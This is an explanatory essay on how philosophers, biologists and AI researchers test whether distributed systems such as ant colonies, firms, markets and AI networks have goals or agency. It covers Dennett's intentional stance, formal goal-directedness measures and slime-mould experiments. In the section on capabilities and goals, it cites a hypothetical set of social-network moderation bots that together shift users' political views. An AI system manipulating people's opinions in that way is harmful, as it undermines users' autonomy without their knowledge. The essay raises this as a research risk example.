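# Tests for whether a distributed system has goals or agency

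## What it means to ask whether a distributed system is an agent

A distributed system is one whose behaviour results from many interacting parts, none of which directs all the others. Examples include ant colonies, committees, markets, firms and networks of AI programs. People often describe such systems as if they had minds, saying that the market is nervous or that the colony is looking for a new nest. Sometimes this is only a figure of speech. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have tried to say when it is more than that, and which observations would distinguish the two cases.

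Two everyday statements illustrate the difficulty: that a firm is pursuing a new strategy, such as selling ink by subscription instead of printers, and that a generation has lost its affection for video games. From outside, the evidence for each looks much the same. Over a few years, thousands of people change their behavior in the same direction, and no single person causes all of the changes.

The difference appears when something disturbs the pattern. If customers reject the subscription, people in the firm will try a lower price or a free printer, and if the executive who thought of the plan leaves, her successor will probably continue it. Suppose a brilliant new game comes out and some of the young people who had stopped playing start again. Nothing about the generation as a whole works to keep them away, because "lost its affection" summarized what many people had separately come to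 feel.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats statements about a company's or country's goals as approximations that can still help people predict events. List and Pettit go further in *Group agency*. They ask whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents or collections of individuals that "give a misleading impression of unity", and answer that some groups are agents over and above their members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took the opposite view, calling talk of group attitudes "plainly metaphorical" (quoted in List, *Group Responsibility*, 2019). For Quinton, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List grants that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but denies that the point applies to firms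 or courts.

The answer matters a good deal in law. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and it did not treat the company as something that could be responsible. List holds that whether the company was an agent must be settled first, on other grounds, because a gap in responsibility, even if it is undesirable, does not prove that a group agent exists to fill it.

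### Parts, goals and agents

A part of a distributed system is a unit that acts on its own local information. Parts that are people, animals or AI agents are more naturally called members. A goal is a condition that the system acts to bring about when it is absent, using different means in different circumstances. An agent is a system organised to use its representations of the world to pursue goals. A group agent is a distributed system that is itself an agent, whether or not its members are.

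List sets out three general conditions for agency and then asks whether any groups meet them. An agent must have representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to interact with its environment in a way that systematically involves both, so that it responds to information and pursues its desires in line with its beliefs. List rejects defining group agency by how people must act together to form a group agent. He considers that approach ad hoc because it would leave open what group agents have in common with human beings and robots.

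On this functional account, a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, whether it is stored in neurons or in filing cabinets. In a firm, the sales figures that managers have accepted can play the role of beliefs, a budget or target can play the role of a desire, and the staff act on both. The three conditions don't require consciousness, so a firm could meet them all without feeling anything. For moral agency, List also requires the capacity to make judgments about right and wrong and to act on them.

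On List's account, even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting the conditions for agency. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, puts more weight on flexibility. He thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent just because it reliably turns to face the sun. His minimal example of an agent is a robot that stands fallen objects upright on a table. It has to register the size, shape, distance and direction of each glass or bottle, and adjust how it moves, grips and lifts. A thermostat, with one switch to throw, looks closer to the sunflower than to the robot, so List and Pettit may disagree about simple devices even though they share a theory. Whether thermostats count as agents matters little, but anyone who wants to call a colony or a market an agent in an interesting sense has to show more than that one part of it registers a state of the world and another part responds.

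A group may also fail an earlier test, that of being a single thing. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, starts from the individuality criterion of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires an agent to be an individual, distinct from its environment and from other systems. A firm has staff, property and accounts that separate it from its suppliers, whereas the boundaries of a generation are two birth years chosen by a demographer.

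### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) approached agency by comparing three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains cogs or chips, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. When even the design is too hard to follow, one can take the intentional stance and predict the system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

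The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those goals in light of those beliefs. Under Dennett's rules for filling in the details, the observer credits the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, and with desires for whatever it believes to be good for it. The observer assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and revises that assumption downward as circumstances dictate.

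If a supermarket's rival publicly announces a new shop across the road, the supermarket will know about it. The supermarket wants to keep its customers, so we can expect it to cut prices before the shop opens. We can make this forecast in seconds, without knowing who sits on the pricing committee.

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He meant this as a middle position between two familiar ones. He agreed with realists that belief is perfectly objective, but argued that an observer can discern it only by adopting the strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

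The worry is that the strategy works too widely. Dennett's own examples include clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. The word "voluminously" matters because the strategy yields perhaps one prediction about lightning, which we could get from physics anyway. It yields hundreds about the supermarket, covering prices, hiring, lawsuits and lobbying, and nobody could derive them from physics. It adds little for the generation that tired of video games, since extending a sales chart by two years would predict about as much as talk of that generation's tastes.

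Some AI researchers have adopted Dennett's approach, partly because it makes the question tractable. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They contrast this with richer philosophical accounts, which may require members to form mental models of their collaborators. List's conditions also seem to require more than successful prediction, since the system must actually have states that play the roles of belief and desire. Pettit holds that a group of people must be able to speak for itself and honour its commitments, which observation from a distance may not be enough to establish.

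### Coordination, joint action and collective intelligence

Much of the confusion about group agents comes from treating every impressive thing a group does as evidence that the group is an agent. Coordinated behaviour is the least demanding of these things. An audience's applause can fall into a common rhythm because each person adjusts to the clapping nearby. Nobody intends the rhythm, and it serves no goal of the audience.

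A simple mechanism does not rule out agency, though. Pettit describes a flock in which each bird is disposed to move towards any food it detects and to stay within a certain distance of its neighbours. He allows that such a flock might sometimes be an agent as it forages across varied environments. He counts ant colonies and beehives as agents without hesitation. The insects work more or less mechanically, yet together they keep the colony going when its nest sites, food sources and enemies change.

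Joint action requires a shared intention, but people who act jointly may not form a group agent. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water. No one can or will attempt the rescue alone, but everybody can see that a human chain would work, and each can count on enough of the others to join. They form the chain and save the child. Nothing about the group as such determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if its members had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would come up with. A corporation or a club, by contrast, has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans, meaning established procedures for working out how to advance its purposes when circumstances change. These procedures remain in place when the members change.

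Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, and a group can have it without having goals of its own. If several hundred visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the average is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. The crowd itself has no goal, though, and if the organisers lost the slips of paper, nobody would expect it to replace them. However, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "collective intelligence" almost as another name for group-level agency.

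Pettit assumes that people, unlike birds and ants, cannot become parts of a group agent through mechanisms they are unaware of. They have to acquiesce in the roles that the organisation gives them. They may do so grudgingly, as when someone takes a job because the alternative is starvation, but they must do so intentionally, at least in the sense that they foresee that their actions contribute to the group's performance. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a case where one might speak of a collective agent although the members have different objectives. But a trader who wants only a good price has not obviously acquiesced in a role in a group, so on Pettit's view a market would probably not be a group agent, even if the intentional stance predicted its behaviour well.

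### Capabilities and goals

Hammond and colleagues, writing about the risks of many AI agents interacting, call a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts exhibits it and no part does so alone. They define an emergent capability as something the group can do that no member can do alone, and an emergent goal as an objective that helps predict what the group does, even where it would be unreasonable to ascribe that objective to any member. A termite colony has both. It builds mounds proficiently, and the goal of building a mound predicts much of its behaviour, though a single termite may be unable to build one and there may be no point in modelling it as trying to.

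A distributed system can have capabilities its parts lack without having a goal, and the reverse is also possible. Hammond and colleagues describe how narrow AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals could be linked into a workflow able to design dangerous compounds that the separate systems could not come close to designing. This workflow need not have a goal. It might run only when somebody enters a request, and if it broke down halfway, nothing in it would try another route.

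Hammond and colleagues illustrate emergent goals with a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out unwelcome content, yet together they subtly and systematically shift users' political views. One could object that shifting opinion on that scale is itself a new capability. A clearer example of a goal without the matching ability is a political party that contests every election, changes its slogans and allies each time, and always loses. Its conduct makes sense only in light of an objective it has no power to reach.

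A steady drift in one direction is not enough to show that the bots collectively have a goal, since the generation and its video games showed the same kind of drift. We would also want to know what happened after the site's owners changed the ranking rules to cancel the drift. If the bots' combined behaviour changed in ways that restored it, there would be some reason to attribute a goal to them.

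### Two behavioural tests

Two of the behavioural tests relevant to group agency are central, and they have separate histories. One, familiar from the study of animal intelligence, is whether the system can solve new problems without information about the solution from a designer, a controller, an experimenter or past selection. An ant colony that repairs a common kind of breach in its nest may be following a routine that evolved over millions of years. If the colony gets round an obstacle unlike any in its history, that explanation becomes less plausible. Success suggests that the system is pursuing an end flexibly, by varying the means. The test excludes outside information because a solution that came from elsewhere is mainly evidence about the intelligence of whoever, or whatever, supplied it.

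The other test comes from work in philosophy and economics on temptation and choice over time. It asks whether a system can bind itself. Self-binding, or precommitment, means restricting one's own future options because one predicts that one would otherwise choose or act badly, as when someone who expects to overspend next month asks the bank to lock her savings away today. A system can pursue an end flexibly without representing itself. Pettit's robot, for example, has to represent bottles but not its own future mistakes. To bind itself, a system must model its own later conduct, judge that conduct bad by its present goals, and act now to prevent it. A legislature seems to do this when it expects to be tempted to cut interest rates before elections and so gives control of them to an independent central bank. The example holds only if the legislature is restraining itself, rather than one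 faction restraining another.

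## When behaviour counts as directed at a goal

In 1890 the American psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings sprinkled on a table fly towards a magnet brought near them, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never travel round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way round. He changes his path to reach the same end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

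James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which rise through water and lodge under an upturned jar, and a frog, which swims back down and escapes beneath the rim. He considered choosing means to pursue an end to be the mark of a mind. One can use the contrast to test whether something has a goal without accepting his conclusion about minds.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two features, persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after being knocked off it, and plasticity as the tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. Their main example is the dung beetle, which has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle heads away from the pile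 wherever it starts, and it holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light from the sky. Beetles that researchers fitted with shields to hide the sky could no longer find their way from the pile.

A ball in a bowl also has both features, since it ends up at the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back after a push, yet hardly anyone would say that it is trying to get there. James's test fits this intuition better, because a ridge glued halfway down the bowl will stop the ball, which will not roll back up and around to a gap. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the correction to be independent of the disturbance. The ball fails this requirement because pushing it up the side also fixes the force with which gravity returns it. When a draught cools a room, by contrast, the heat that corrects the temperature comes from a separate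 mechanism, which could be disconnected without affecting the draught.

A thermostat therefore meets Nagel's condition. It fits James's less well because it has only one means to its end. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and cannot close a window instead. A heat-seeking missile can reach its target in more ways. It converges on an aircraft from many launch points and turns when the aircraft turns, although it may fly into a hill in between. It will also follow a flare, which shows that the goal to attribute to it is reaching a source of heat rather than an aircraft in particular.

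Babcock and McShea count more things as goal-directed than Nagel does. For them, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They deny that the rock is an agent, since it controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium drives its own flagellum to swim towards food. They explain the difference with two swimmers who both move steadily out to sea. A rip current carries one of them out although she swims against it, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second moves out to sea because of something she wants.

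This matters for distributed systems because the source of direction in them is often hard to locate. Babcock and McShea mention the rails of the Aldabra atoll, birds whose lineage has repeatedly evolved flightlessness. They regard the trend as persistent and plastic, but they do not call the lineage an agent, because the island's ecology supplies the direction. Many apparent goals of markets may be like this. If firms in an industry return to the same low price after every attempt to raise it, their customers may be pushing them back each time.

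### The kitchen robot

Pettit's bottle-righting robot illustrates what an observer would have to check. Suppose the observer lays a bottle on its side in a kitchen and the robot stands it up. One success proves little, so she also tries a wine glass, a heavy jug, and a bottle at the far end of the counter, pointing the other way. She puts a chopping board in the robot's path, knocks a bottle over again just after the robot has righted it, and checks that the robot leaves standing bottles alone. If the robot does what the goal requires in each case, its behaviour has situational robustness, meaning that the pattern persists when the circumstances change.

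She should also vary the robot itself, for example by fitting a different wheel, covering one of its two cameras, or running it on a weak battery. If it still gets the bottles upright, even if more slowly, its behaviour has internal robustness, meaning that the pattern persists when the parts change. Nineteenth-century physiologists did a similar test on headless frogs. When they put acid on a frog's right knee, its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Eduard Pflüger argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the stump.

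Each kind of robustness can occur without the other. An arm on a bottling line that repeats the same swing every four seconds will keep doing so after engineers replace its motor and bearings, but it will miss a bottle that lies ten centimetres to the left. Groups more often have the opposite weakness. Suppose four people share a flat, and fallen bottles never stay on their kitchen floor for long, even after a big party, perhaps because one of the four cannot bear mess. If she moves out or stops caring, the bottles will stay where they fall. In that case, the tidiness was robust across situations because of her goal, and the household itself had no goal.

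Even a system that passes both sets of checks may not be an agent. The robot could be a marionette with strings too thin to see. The puppeteer notices each fallen bottle and moves the robot to pick it up, and if a string breaks, she uses the others. An observer who assumes the robot wants the bottles upright will predict its behaviour very well, but the beliefs and the desire belong to the puppeteer.

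The other troublesome case is a complete look-up table. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would hold a conversation by consulting a stored list of all the sensible conversations of a given length. A kitchen robot could likewise use a table that gives the right movement for every possible sequence of camera images. Nothing in it would represent where the bottle was. Its programmers would have done all the thinking in advance, and the robot would only look up each movement. If somebody deleted one row, the robot would fail only in that sequence, whereas a robot that lost its representation of distance would misjudge bottles all over the kitchen.

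In practice, the look-up table is less of a worry than the puppeteer. Even if the robot's camera distinguished only a thousand scenes, a table covering every sequence of ten scenes would need 10<sup>30</sup> rows, far more than all the computers in the world could store. An observer who sees a robot cope with varied and unexpected kitchens can safely assume it isn't using one. But puppeteers are common. Pilots fly drones from another continent, and a company that adapts cleverly to every setback may be carrying out one owner's instructions.

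### Measuring goal-directedness

In Dennett's intentional stance, the observer judges when it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns that judgement into a calculation. The observer records the system's inputs and outputs and compares two hypotheses. The device hypothesis is that the system follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". The agent hypothesis is that the system has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it.

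There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the observer works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be under each and takes a weighted average. In the ideal version of the method, shorter descriptions get more weight. Let D be the average for devices and A the average for agents. If the observer starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

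On this approach a falling stone is a device, because Newtonian physics predicts its curved path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning takes one line to state.

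Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square ahead. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of its path was 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. The difference is 6.85, so the path was about 944 (e<sup>6.85</sup>) times as probable on the agent hypothesis, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was 944/945, or about 99.9 per cent.

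A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because a simple rule was unlikely to get it there at all. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. When a triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another, the result depended on the observer's assumptions. It was clearly an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise the device hypothesis fitted better. The result would also depend on the observer's assumptions for a triangle heading for a corner of the grid, since the list of goals contained only balloons.

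MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much an observer gains by supposing that a system pursues a particular goal, compared with supposing that it acts at random. They represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system may pursue a goal well or badly, so they consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level they construct the most random behaviour that would achieve it, in order to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They call the resulting measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, entropy being a measure of randomness. For one decision between n options, the formula is:

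MEG = max<sub>p</sub> E[log p(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here p ranges over the constructed patterns of behaviour, and E is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The pattern that best predicts its behaviour also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this pattern gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a pattern of random moves, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

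A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because always avoiding it is no more likely to happen by accident than always reaching it.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, which lowered the MEG of the best policy for reaching it. Success is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing a goal if many ways of behaving would have achieved it.

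MEG has practical limits that matter more for firms than for simulated mice. An observer can't calculate it from records alone, because the calculation requires running various policies in the system's environment, and nobody can rerun a car manufacturer's last ten years under a different strategy. The score also reflects behaviour in the circumstances the system usually meets, so it doesn't test situational robustness. A supposed goal may predict behaviour well in those circumstances and fail elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and the observer in the kitchen was using her chopping board for this purpose.

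### Adding another agent

In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood* (1999), Huhns and Singh suggest a test that doesn't require a goal or a utility function. An observer takes software that somebody claims is an agent and adds another program of the same type. If the programs are agents, each should behave differently in the presence of the other. The observer compares two set-ups that are identical except for the extra program, and looks for a difference in what can happen to resources relevant to the task.

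Huhns and Singh apply this test to a network of sensing programs that track vehicles. The programs pass because an added sensor changes the others' behaviour by helping to confirm or reject the tracks they propose. Some programs that search the web for documents fail, because adding a second one just gives the user two copies of each document. Mere interference does not count, since two programs that share a processor may both slow down whether or not they are agents.

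The test depends only on observed behaviour, so in principle one could apply it to a whole group. A supermarket, for example, changes its prices when another opens across the road, but a generation does not obviously do anything different because another generation exists. However, the test detects sociability, and a system can have either sociability or a goal without the other. Two kitchen robots that righted bottles superbly but ignored each other would fail. Two magnets on a table might pass, since each moves when the other comes near, yet magnets were James's example of something with no goal. Huhns and Singh present their proposal as a test, not a definition, and do not claim that passing it is necessary or sufficient for being an agent.

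### The triviality problem

Every system acts as though it were maximising some utility function, so doing so is not enough to show that a system has a goal. For example, if a function assigns the value 7 to every outcome, no action can do better than any other, and whatever the system does is optimal. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have similarly known for decades that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

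Banning constant functions does not help much either, because one can assign 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to all others. By that measure, the generation that lost interest in video games perfectly maximises giving them up at exactly the rate it did. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give similar examples in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

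The formal measures handle the constant function easily. If a system can't improve on an outcome, an observer who supposes that it wants that outcome can predict its actions no better than chance, so the MEG is zero. Tailor-made functions are harder to handle, because every system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the goal over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

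Another remedy is to penalise complexity, as Orseau and colleagues do by giving more weight to short descriptions. A utility function that lists every step of a path is as long as the path, so it explains nothing. Nor does a goal help explain the broken thermostat, since "it wants to output 20 degrees" is no shorter than "it outputs 20 degrees". Both remedies work, but the observer must decide either which variables may figure in a goal or which language to use when measuring description length.

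### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want to get that piece, get any cheese, end its hunger, or keep the cheese from other mice. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different piece. But one can always add another condition to a goal, which again leaves two goals to tell apart.

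Rajcic and Søgaard also change the mouse's surroundings. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour. The same is true if the grid instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases seem less damaging, because the formula gives both a score of zero, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide. In a grid without cheese, there is no evidence about whether the mouse wants any.

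A second mouse causes a more serious problem. If both are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and one might move away from the cheese as a bluff. The observer then has to model what each mouse believes about the other, including what it believes about the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Distributed systems normally have this problem. The observer can avoid it by treating the group as a single system, but that assumes an answer to whether the group is one agent.

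Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, though they admit that their choice of classifier could explain the result. It is also doubtful whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

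Abel and colleagues make the more general claim that agency is always relative to a frame of reference. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't apply any of these without first making a choice:

- **Boundary.** A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick. In the same way, one could draw the boundary of an ant colony around the ants alone or include their scent trails.
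- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In less obvious cases, the answer can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- **Goal.** Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones such as the rock's.
- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts, if any change of output counts, but one could equally call it a fixed rule that never changes.

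A frame is a set of these four choices. Abel and colleagues argue that the same system may be an agent in one frame and not in another. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have yet to define a frame precisely or prove the claim formally.

They also call the choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. Speed is relative to a frame of reference too, yet there are good reasons to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise accept that measures of goal-directedness might be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be selected by how well they predict or explain. In the shared flat, one observer may draw the boundary around the household and attribute to it the goal of a tidy kitchen, while another may draw it around the flatmate who hates mess. Their predictions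 about the bottles will match until she moves out. The first observer will then expect the others to start picking bottles up, the second will expect the bottles to stay on the floor, and they can check which prediction was right.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, want to distinguish an observer's model of a system from the system's own organisation. They cite Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that seem to regulate their behaviour towards a goal but contain no model of their surroundings. They propose that an agent's own processes compress small-scale detail into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain what its parts do. They discuss the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs out. When the link between warmth and low oxygen is reversed, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response.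 Here temperature serves as a signal for the bacterium, regardless of which variables a biologist uses to describe it.

An observer still has to discover which variables play this role by intervening and checking whether the predictions hold. The same is true of the marionette. If the observer only moves bottles around the kitchen, the marionette will behave the same way whether it wants them upright or someone upstairs does. But the two explanations predict different behaviour once someone cuts the strings.

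## Solving new problems without outside guidance

Cutting a marionette's strings would reveal a puppeteer who was directing it at that moment, but not someone who had worked out the solutions beforehand, as the programmers of a look-up table do. An observer has to rule out both kinds of help before crediting a system with solving a problem itself.

Suppose an ant colony has collected syrup from a dish for a week, and an experimenter then stands the dish in a tray of water. Two days later, the ants are carrying syrup home over a bridge of pine needles. They have solved a new problem without outside guidance if three conditions hold.

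The problem must be new, both to the system and to its ancestors or designers. Novelty is a matter of degree. If an experiment confronts ants with a tray of water, for example, none of their ancestors ever met that tray, but many met water. The observer therefore has to say what is new about the problem and why an inherited routine would not have been enough to solve it.

The system may receive outside information about the problem but not about the solution. Past selection counts as an outside source. For example, if ants must cross water in a tray to reach syrup, they may smell where the syrup is, because they cannot tell from the smell how to cross. If the experimenter left a twig across one corner of the tray, she would be supplying part of the solution.

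The observer must also judge success by a goal that the system was already pursuing. The colony was collecting syrup before the tray arrived, so the amount of syrup that reaches the nest is a fair measure. Without this condition, an observer could choose a goal afterwards to fit whatever the system did, and any system would pass. If the ants had merely crowded round the rim of the tray, she could have claimed that their goal was to guard it.

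Past selection is the hardest source of guidance to exclude, because every organism owes its abilities to it. If that disqualified a solution, no animal or person could pass. A more reasonable requirement is that selection supplied only general abilities and the system itself combined them into the solution.

### Going uphill to get further down

Even if a system meets these conditions, one clever part might have produced the solution. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), the computer scientist Richard Watson tries to describe a kind of problem-solving that belongs to the whole. He starts with a ball rolling down a slope. The ball stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is much lower ground beyond the next rise. To get there, it would have to go uphill for a while in the right direction. The equivalent in psychology is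 delayed gratification, which means temporarily moving away from a goal in order to reach it later, as when a child leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two.

Watson requires an uphill detour to depend on information about the landscape, since a ball shaken at random sometimes goes uphill too. A ball with momentum has a little of this information, because its speed reflects the slope it has just come down. If the ground ahead is similar, momentum may carry it over a small rise to somewhere lower. But momentum records only one direction, and the ball loses that record when it turns. A system with more detailed information could make longer detours through places that look much worse in the short term.

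The parts of a system all get stuck when they conflict, because one part cannot improve its position without making things worse for another. Watson therefore measures the success of the whole by the goals of its parts. By this measure, the whole is more of an agent than its parts if its organisation enables them to do what they were already doing, but better.

Suppose four friends each use one of two messaging apps. Each gets one point for every friend on the same app, and an extra point for using the newer app, which has better features. While all four use the old app, they have 3 points each, or 12 in total. Then Ana breaks her phone, and the replacement has only the new app. Ana now has 1 point and the others have 2 each, for a total of 7. Normally she would reinstall the old app, and the group would go back to 12.

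But suppose the others are in the habit of copying Ana because this has worked before. As they switch one by one, the total goes from 7 to 6, then to 9, then to 16. Nobody planned the dip or calculated that the total would rise afterward. The group got through it because of who copies whom, which is roughly what Watson means by knowledge held in the relations among the parts.

Watson describes computer models in which such relations develop without a teacher. A shock repeatedly disturbs a network of simple units, and the network settles into a stable state each time. Each time, the connections change slightly to favour combinations of states that have occurred together. The network tends to reach good solutions from more starting points than bad ones, so it visits good solutions more often, and learning makes them even easier to reach. Eventually it also finds good solutions that it has never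 visited before. In a related model of a social network, self-interested agents could choose which of their relationships to focus on. The total benefit sometimes fell along the way, but it ended up higher than when the relationships were fixed.

Watson also considers whether the organisation would still count if a designer had imposed it. He suggests we might reserve the term "agent" for systems whose parts can acquire the helpful relationships themselves. That would exclude outside guidance, much as the ant test does.

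Watson's measure can conflict with common judgments about agency. If an army loses half its soldiers taking a hill, and the soldiers wanted to live, it does worse on this measure than if they had all run home. Yet most people would say that the army showed more agency by taking the hill. Watson accepts that the answer changes if one attributes different goals to the parts, and he does not claim to say what the whole wants. His account is more useful for finding out whether a solution came from the relations among the parts.

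### Slime moulds and the smell of food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can grow large enough to see with the naked eye. It works as a distributed system, a network of tubes that contract rhythmically without any point directing the others. According to *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design*, the rhythm at each point depends on the rhythm of neighbouring points and on whether food or light is nearby.

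In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill the corridors of a small maze and then put food at two places in it. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a thick tube along the shortest path between the two pieces of food. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* credits this result with starting a series of studies in which slime moulds laid out railway networks and found short routes connecting many points.

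The experimenters did not show the mould which route to keep, but chemicals from the food might have guided it. If the walls of a maze confine these chemicals to the corridors, they get weaker with distance along the corridors. Anything that moves towards the stronger smell will then take a short route without having to compare routes. This matters less when the mould starts off filling the whole maze, since it only has to keep some tubes and lose others. But that has a simple explanation too. The mould widens the tubes that carry nutrients and prunes the rest, and a short tube carries more fluid than a long one of the same width at the same pressure.

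Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, accept that the mould follows a physical minimisation principle and see this as a basic case of goal-directed activity. Others would say it shows there is no need to mention goals. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how different fields would interpret the maze. A control theorist would see a set of feedback loops, and a computer scientist would see an optimisation algorithm running on living material. A developmental biologist would see many competent local regions working towards a common goal. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the mould is solving anything, because it has no representation of the maze. They would not expect practice in one maze to help a mould in another, so an experiment on this could test their interpretation.

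A trap tests more clearly whether a slime mould can do more than follow the smell of food. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues placed slime moulds in front of a U-shaped barrier with a sugar solution behind it. The sugar diffused through the jelly the moulds crawled on, so following it led them into the bottom of the U. To get out, a mould had to move away from the food and round one of the arms. A slime mould leaves a trail of slime as it crawls, and it tends to avoid places that already have slime. On clean jelly, nearly all of the moulds reached the sugar. When the experimenters coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that a mould could not distinguish its own trail, only about a third did.

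The control is useful because it shows where the moulds got their information. The smell of the sugar pointed the wrong way, so it could not have guided them out. They used their own marks as a memory outside the body. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* makes the more cautious claim that the secretions may help the mould avoid places it has already explored.

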